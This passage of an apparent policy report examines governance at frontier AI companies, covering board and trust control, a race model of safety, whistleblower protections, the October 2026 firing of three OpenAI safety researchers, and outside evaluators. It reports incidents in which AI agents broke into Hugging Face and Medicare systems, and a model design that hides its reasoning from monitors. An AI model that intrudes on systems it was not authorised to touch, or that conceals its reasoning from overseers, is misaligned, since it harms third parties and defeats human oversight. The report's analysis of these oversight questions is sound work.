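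It isn't clear that such a decision would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for the company to defer to the board on releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The public accounts of the filing don't mention any power for this committee to halt a model.

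#### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control another special share, Class F. It always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Amodei needs the support of at least three others on most questions. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Each founder also holds about 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they control roughly 61% of the vote.

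The founders' share was a late addition, absent from the first of the prospectus's seven drafts, according to the comparison in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share will disappear if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days then pass, about a year and a half in all. The Trust would then keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would decide the other seats.

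The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Founder control has some merit, because a shareholder who wants quicker profits can't force Anthropic to release a model, and seven people have to be persuaded rather than one. But nobody can use an ordinary shareholder vote to make the founders more careful, either. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the Trust's directors tried to intervene.

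#### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic says that the existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time, so they wouldn't lose money by delaying a model. Frazier calls the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the original trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

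The Trust should have five members. The four named by October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported Stubbs's appointment that month. Before he joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston observed that the trustees knew more about foreign policy and economics than about the risk of losing control of AI. Stubbs has a strong scientific background, but alignment is not his field. If Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would need outside help to decide whom to believe.

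Kingston also questioned whether the Trust had chosen a majority of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had, but he came to think the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, as one of the Trust's choices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The board has seven members, so if one of the Trust's four directors is a founder, the other three need her vote, or that of a director elected by the shareholders, to overrule Dario Amodei. The trustees could replace her, but only if they were willing to start a public fight with the founders.

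#### How Anthropic could change the structure

The 2023 account by the Trust's lawyers described several ways to amend the arrangement, including one that allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. Fortune was still describing a power of this kind as a kill switch in June 2026. Critics had noticed it long before, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued more broadly that the Trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if its drafters meant well.

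The listing has changed who could overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule them together with employees, who have a separate class of shares with votes on a few special matters. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would be very difficult because several groups must agree.

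These terms protect the Trust more from outside investors than from a popular group of founders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped defeat its board without having any votes, and Anthropic's employees have some. They might act differently from OpenAI's employees, since many joined because of the company's reputation for safety and have promised much of their stock to charity. But the trustees would have to win these employees over, in competition with the people who hired them.

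### What the directors owe, and who can sue

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company can consider safety, but they generally have to justify it as ultimately good for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

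The law doesn't rank these interests. A court will normally accept a board's decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a sensible person could have approved it. A board could therefore delay a model at great expense or release it after a brief review, and defend either choice as a reasonable balance.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Someone whose hospital loses power after an AI-assisted attack might be able to sue for the damage, but not for the directors' failure to give enough weight to public safety. Shareholders who meet the threshold could bring that claim, though winning might reduce the value of their shares. They could also sue because the company had been too cautious.

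Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them directly accountable to it. The company created the Trust to supply some of that accountability.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security. Under the memorandum, the company's certificate of incorporation must require them to consider only the mission on these issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. This rule would help a director who wanted to stop a model, because nobody could fairly accuse that director of neglecting investors. It would be stronger if OpenAI explained which decisions it covers. The company could, for example, treat the choice to resume testing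 on July 7 as an engineering matter outside the rule.

California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's commitments without owning any shares. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Those meetings may be frequent enough for the office to notice a slow decline in safety staffing, but only two weeks passed between the June 27 warning and the attack on Hugging Face.

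The memorandum also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in that report when the safety committee had delayed a model, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and what resources it has. Even a short list of the committee's interventions would make Kolter's testimony much more useful.

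### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other companies have fewer formal limits on their leaders. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. Google DeepMind has its own safety reviewers, but no outside trust or nonprofit can replace the people they report to. Nothing public suggests that Alphabet's board was behind the limits on Gemini 4 Argon.

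Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way, so its shareholders could not have forced him to delay the Muse agent. In autumn 2026, investors went to Delaware's Court of Chancery to challenge a reorganization meant to preserve his control, The Legal 500 reported. Meta's record on children's safety gives some idea of how much shareholders can do. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

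xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. Since xAI has no known rule tying a crossed threshold to a release decision, an employee who wanted to stop a model there would, in the end, have to convince Musk.

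## Do competition and profit push safety down?

Competition gives frontier AI companies a reason to skimp on precautions against risks that mainly affect outsiders. Customers and investors sometimes press for more precautions, mostly against failures that would hurt them. Even founders who control a company's votes face both pressures, because they need revenue to pay for chips.

### A model of the race

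*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how a race between teams to build a powerful AI first can end in a disaster that nobody wants. In its model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

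A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with any safety level below 0.8. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. The follower would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of about 0.2, which is the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

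The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.5, the risk rises to 80% if the lead shrinks to 0.1, and the leader can choose complete safety if its lead is 0.5 or more. If e fell to 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety.

Adding rivals usually makes safety worse. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to companies whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, with e still at 0.5.

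| Whose capability each company knows | Risk with two companies | Risk with five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

However, extra rivals can lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins and each company knows only its own capability. This is because weakness makes a company reckless, and a weak company is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

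The table also shows that the risk is lowest when no company knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. In the cases shown, the risk is lower when companies know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own, though this order can reverse when enmity is high. Public benchmarks, which show each company how close its rivals are, could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what the companies would know without them. These results are no reason to avoid inspecting safeguards, because the knowledge in the model is about capabilities, not precautions.

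The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model's assumptions are severe. It assumes one race with a single winner, whereas real companies sell products side by side and compete repeatedly for the same customers. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though in practice some, such as training an agent to follow instructions, also improve the product. And it assumes that a disaster harms the company that caused it no more than anyone else, which leaves out lawsuits and lost customers. More realistic assumptions on these points would probably make the leader more careful. But the teams in the model also know the odds exactly, and a real company that underestimates them will take more risk than it intends.

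### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence of the incentives real companies face, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. Wang and Soni (2026), who read a draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. It described safety work as "resource-intensive," with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes a warning in the public version that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," which is close to the central assumption of the race model.

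Anthropic also expects a company's lead to help it get further ahead. In the filing, it described its own use of Claude as "continuously accelerating our pace of development." Anthropic calculated that by April 2026, this usage would have cost more each month at customer prices than the company spent on staff, excluding stock. The monthly figure grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

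Customer prices probably overstate what the usage cost Anthropic, and heavy use doesn't prove fast progress. But METR, which spent August to October inside the company, also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, Tech Trenches reported. If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, the company that comes first gains more than one round of sales. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for such research therefore restricts something the company presents to investors as an advantage.

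According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also told investors that poor management of safety risks could hurt its brand and finances, and that rivals might not take similar precautions. Prospectuses list many risks, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. The statements about what brings in revenue are better evidence.

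Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slower pace. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that he had meant models that can fully automate AI research, not current ones. The distinction is reasonable, but it exempts the releases that bring in money now.

### Pay, computing power and staff

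Anthropic pays its employees partly in stock. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delay took 10% off the price. A catastrophe could wipe out the full amount, which gives shareholders a reason to be cautious too, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at the end of June, while the hijacked-computer attack that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The public would bear much of the difference. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, which weakens their personal motive for speed, although they may still want the gift to be large. Public accounts of the filing don't describe any executive bonus that depends on meeting safety goals.

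Anthropic didn't disclose how much money it spends on safety research. Wang and Soni reported that the company had said earlier that safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. The research total excludes computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing was lower. That week may also have been unusual.

Comparing this 6% with OpenAI's pledge of 20% would be misleading because the pledge was a share of a fixed 2023 total. The companies may also count different work as safety. For example, a monitor that catches agents breaking rules both protects the public and makes the product more reliable, so a company could reasonably count it as safety or product work.

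Staff numbers have the same problem. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 or more it moved towards alignment and related projects were about 2% of its workforce and a larger share of its technical staff. Without knowing how many people already worked on safety, outsiders can't tell whether this was a small adjustment or a major change.

### What a six-week delay costs

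According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic keeps selling its current models while it postpones training the next one, so the delay risks only the extra sales the next model would have brought.

Revenue had grown by 45% over the quarter. Suppose the next model would also raise sales by 45%, and that starting its training six weeks late delays its release by six weeks. The extra sales would come to about $580 million a week, or $3.5 billion over the six weeks. This rough estimate could be too high, since some growth comes from new customers for existing models. The cost to Anthropic depends on what customers do during the delay.

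| What happens to the extra sales | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Customers wait, then buy everything they would have bought | $34 million |
| Anthropic loses six weeks of extra sales, then catches up | $3.5 billion |
| The same, and rivals take 5% of its current sales for a year | $6.8 billion |

The first figure is six weeks' interest on $3.5 billion at 8.5%, roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt. The 5% in the last row is an illustration, not a forecast. The estimates differ only in how much revenue Anthropic loses rather than postpones, and the highest is about 200 times the lowest.

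PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect the lower end. A lead on benchmarks fades within a year or so, but businesses that have built Claude's coding tool into their software and compliance systems can't easily replace it. But Dagens PS reported that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest customers have no long contracts. Most customers would probably wait six weeks, but losing one very large customer could cost more than the delay.

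Computing fees continue during a delay. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised chips arrive, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $4.3 billion over six weeks. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or study alignment, so the fees add to the cost of waiting only for chips that sit idle. But because the fees are fixed, most of any lost revenue is lost profit.

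*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead and has less time left for caution with the next model.

Investors showed no sign of alarm at the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. AI shares had fallen sharply in September, after Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown. Investors may worry more about a long slowdown across the industry than a short one at a single company.

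### Who punishes unsafe companies?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that safety sells because businesses want models they can control and understand. This is plausible, since a bank that lets an agent into its records needs to know the agent will stop when told to. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes expects agent failures to cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust. These costs should grow as customers give agents access to more important systems. Recruits can also punish a company for weak safety by accepting a rival's offer, which hurts because good researchers are scarce.

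Insurers could encourage caution by charging safer AI companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But they need records of past losses to set those prices, and there are none for the worst AI disasters. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might not have adequate insurance for claims over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company without insurance has some reason to be careful because it pays for its own losses, but no insurer inspects its safeguards or charges it more for weak ones.

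The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of whether customers punish unsafe companies, because the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in by OpenAI's agents both became public then. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's reputation for safety doesn't seem to have made up for weaker models, though OpenAI might have done even better without the incidents. The Hugging Face attack also hadn't touched the data of OpenAI's customers, who may be less likely to leave when an agent breaks into a stranger's files than when it deletes their own.

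### Slowing down together

A shared slowdown would remove much of the penalty for caution. If both companies in the worked example agreed to complete safety, the leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could do better by secretly lowering its safety level to just under 0.8 and winning, so the agreement would last only if somebody could check that both companies were keeping to it.

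OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on testing and security don't fall behind, Business Standard reported. Its November essay, signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set no numerical threshold or timetable and named no body to enforce the limits. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours of his September request for a waiver from competition law, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

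Companies need a waiver because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a pact on the pace of AI development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

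Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to carry out a slowdown, not just that they publicly agreed one would be wise.

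Other antitrust officials share FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's doubts about an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for companies to coordinate on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation of this kind. A 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department partly supports them. It reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing warnings about attacks makes every company safer, but it does little to slow the race because companies are still rewarded for finishing first.

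The officials have reason to be suspicious. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls the European case against carmakers that had colluded over exhaust-cleaning technology. Rivals who are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products can also agree to withhold improvements the public would want. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Tech Trenches adds that testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods cost a newcomer trying to reach the frontier a much larger share of its money than they cost Anthropic. A narrow waiver would meet some of these objections if it covered only named safety measures, required officials to be present at the discussions and expired after a fixed period. A company that decides on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November, doesn't need a waiver.

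### How to tell which pressure is stronger

The most useful comparison would be between a company's losses after a serious incident and its losses after a delay. Companies know how many business customers renew their contracts and could publish the figures for the six months after each kind of event. If customers leave a company that falls six weeks behind but stay with one whose agents attack a third party, the market rewards speed over caution. The comparison would have to account for the quality of the models on sale at the time, since not doing so is the main weakness of the third-quarter evidence.

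The share of research computing used for safety would provide another test if companies published it every quarter under a fixed definition. If the race model is right, the share should fall when a rival catches up. If customers and investors reward safety, the share should hold steady when a rival catches up and rise after an incident, including one at another company. Anthropic has promised to publish more data on how it uses its models to build their successors, and it could include this figure.

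## Can employees raise the alarm?

Employees at frontier AI companies can raise the alarm, and some have. But managers can ignore a warning, and the law protects employees only when they tell certain people about certain dangers.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI in late October, citing The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress. If the account is right, the two employees had found the gap that OpenAI admitted after the attack,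 when it said its monitors had not covered those tests.

Staff see the logs, while directors and regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them. Wiblin argues that pressure from employees works partly because companies fear it will be harder to keep and hire talent if their staff decide they are working for the bad guys. A researcher whom rivals would readily hire therefore has more influence than most whistleblowers, at least until the company decides it can do without them.

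### From exit agreements to hotlines

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize it. If he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

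That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

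Companies have since written better policies. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But some of Google's British contracts still contained a lifetime ban on criticism in October 2026. A weakness of all these policies is that the employer decides whether someone raised a concern properly or broke a rule while doing it.

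### What California's law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives some employees a right they can enforce in court. As enacted, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents," such as a loss of control that injures someone. An alignment researcher may well qualify, but someone who only trains models probably doesn't. The law also excludes contractors.

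The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behavior, including helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control. The dangerous activities don't have to be illegal, which addresses part of the 2024 complaint.

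Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover legal fees if they win. The employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

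Shifting the burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. But SB 53 might not have helped her, because harm spread across many separate users isn't the single incident the law requires.

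The table assumes that the employee and the danger both meet the law's conditions.

| Whom the employee tells | Does SB 53 protect the report? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes | The manager has a deadline to meet and does nothing |
| The anonymous internal channel | Yes | Few people knew the facts, so colleagues guess who reported them |
| A board member | Probably | The director is part-time and relies on executives for context |
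| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Officials lack the expertise to act quickly |
| An outside evaluator | No | The company treats the conversation as a leak |
| A journalist | No | The company fires the employee and perhaps sues |

### The dismissals of October 1

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and all three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. The Standard quotes a September post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

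OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note reprinted by Financial Express, its research leaders added that they had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said that OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns and that debating the details publicly wouldn't be productive.

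Each researcher reports a different explanation from the company. Korbak says he was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the attack. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

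OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

On October 8, the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They denied leaking and said they had followed the working norms of the time, in discussion with directors and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping its outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was still finalizing contracts with evaluators and agreed that people should be able to monitor frontier models.

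*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Hindustan Times, explains much of the background. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had been hired by METR to help read the Hugging Face logs. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear.

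Greenblatt denies being the source. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Balesni had been arguing that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt, and that he first removed company secrets from his written proposal.

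The disappearing messages gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to be suspicious, and deleting them may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers. But deleted chats don't prove a leak, and OpenAI hasn't publicly identified any secret that one of the three passed on. Wiblin thinks the three different reasons, given in simultaneous meetings, look like pretexts. That suspicion is reasonable, though a single leak investigation could also find different violations by different people.

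The public still doesn't know who spoke to The Information or what the larger breach of trust was. It is also unclear what Wang did wrong, since OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups.

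A similar case occurred earlier, in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Resigning, and signing a letter

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, resigned on September 8 with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives." The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

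Giving up the money made Coxon more credible, but his warning contained little that an investigator could use. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. Someone who quits also loses access to logs and meetings, and so can't report later problems.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, was perhaps more informative. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The probability is his personal estimate, but his statement about the missing plan describes work he runs.

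Employees can also speak as a group. Wang and other staff at several major developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing two months later. Signing such a letter is safer than going to a journalist, because it discloses no secrets and a company would find it awkward to punish every signatory. Such a letter can influence a company's policy, but because it discloses no secrets, it won't reveal that a particular test is going wrong.

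### Telling an outside evaluator about a lawful practice

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company plans to use a design that hides more of a model's reasoning. No law forbids the design. She thinks it will prevent monitors from catching an agent planning an attack, and she tells an evaluator from METR.

Her job probably brings her under SB 53, but the danger is harder to fit into the statute. She could argue that a model capable of serious hacking becomes a specific and substantial danger once nobody can monitor it. The company could reply that a less readable model is only one step towards a possible harm. A court might accept either argument.

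She would probably still lose because of whom she told. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A nonprofit's evaluator is none of these, even with a desk in the company's office, so her protection would depend on the company's permission. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic now tells staff to share information with METR, but not about model architectures.

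If she had first taken the same concern to her manager, she might have a case that the company was punishing her for that internal report. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the conversation with METR alone. Balesni, who says he raised his proposal with a director and a senior executive, could try a similar argument.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help with part of this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, which could include a lawful practice. The bill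 offers no reward for reporting. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

The version Grassley introduced covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act, so the researcher's conversation with METR would remain unprotected. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections, but for three years it would override state rules aimed at AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. If the override included SB 53's protections for employees, they would depend much more on the strength of the federal protections.

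### Secrets about model designs

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A rival that learns how Astra works could save months of research, and a foreign government would want the same information. Secrecy can also help safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has publicly worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor, and a leaked design for such a model would make that race easier to join. A company that never fired anyone for leaking would soon have trouble protecting its model weights too.

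But investigators and evaluators also need employees to speak freely. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, the firings very likely had some such effect. Korbak was OpenAI's link to the evaluator, and the company never told the public which of his conversations it considered unacceptable, so a cautious colleague would have fewer such conversations.

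In most cases, an employee can describe a danger without revealing the model's design. An evaluator needs to know how much less of its reasoning a new model writes down and what the monitors now miss, but rarely needs to know the architecture that caused the change. OpenAI itself published the finding most relevant to safety, that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. The rules should name the evaluators, list the few subjects that are off limits, and provide an approved channel that keeps a record, so that staff don't need to use Signal and both sides have evidence in a dispute. Employees also need someone they can take a concern to when it involves an off-limits subject, such as a director or a government official with the right to see it.

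When a firing is disputed, someone other than management needs to review the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could hire an outside lawyer to read the investigation file, interview the three researchers and publish a short finding on whether they had leaked anything. The finding wouldn't have to describe the design.

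## Can outside evaluators see enough and report freely?

Six people from METR can now see much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, and they can publish their findings without permission. OpenAI has given four outside organizations narrower tasks on more restrictive terms, although Sam Altman had promised outsiders the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators can't require either company to act on their findings.

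### What a useful assessment needs

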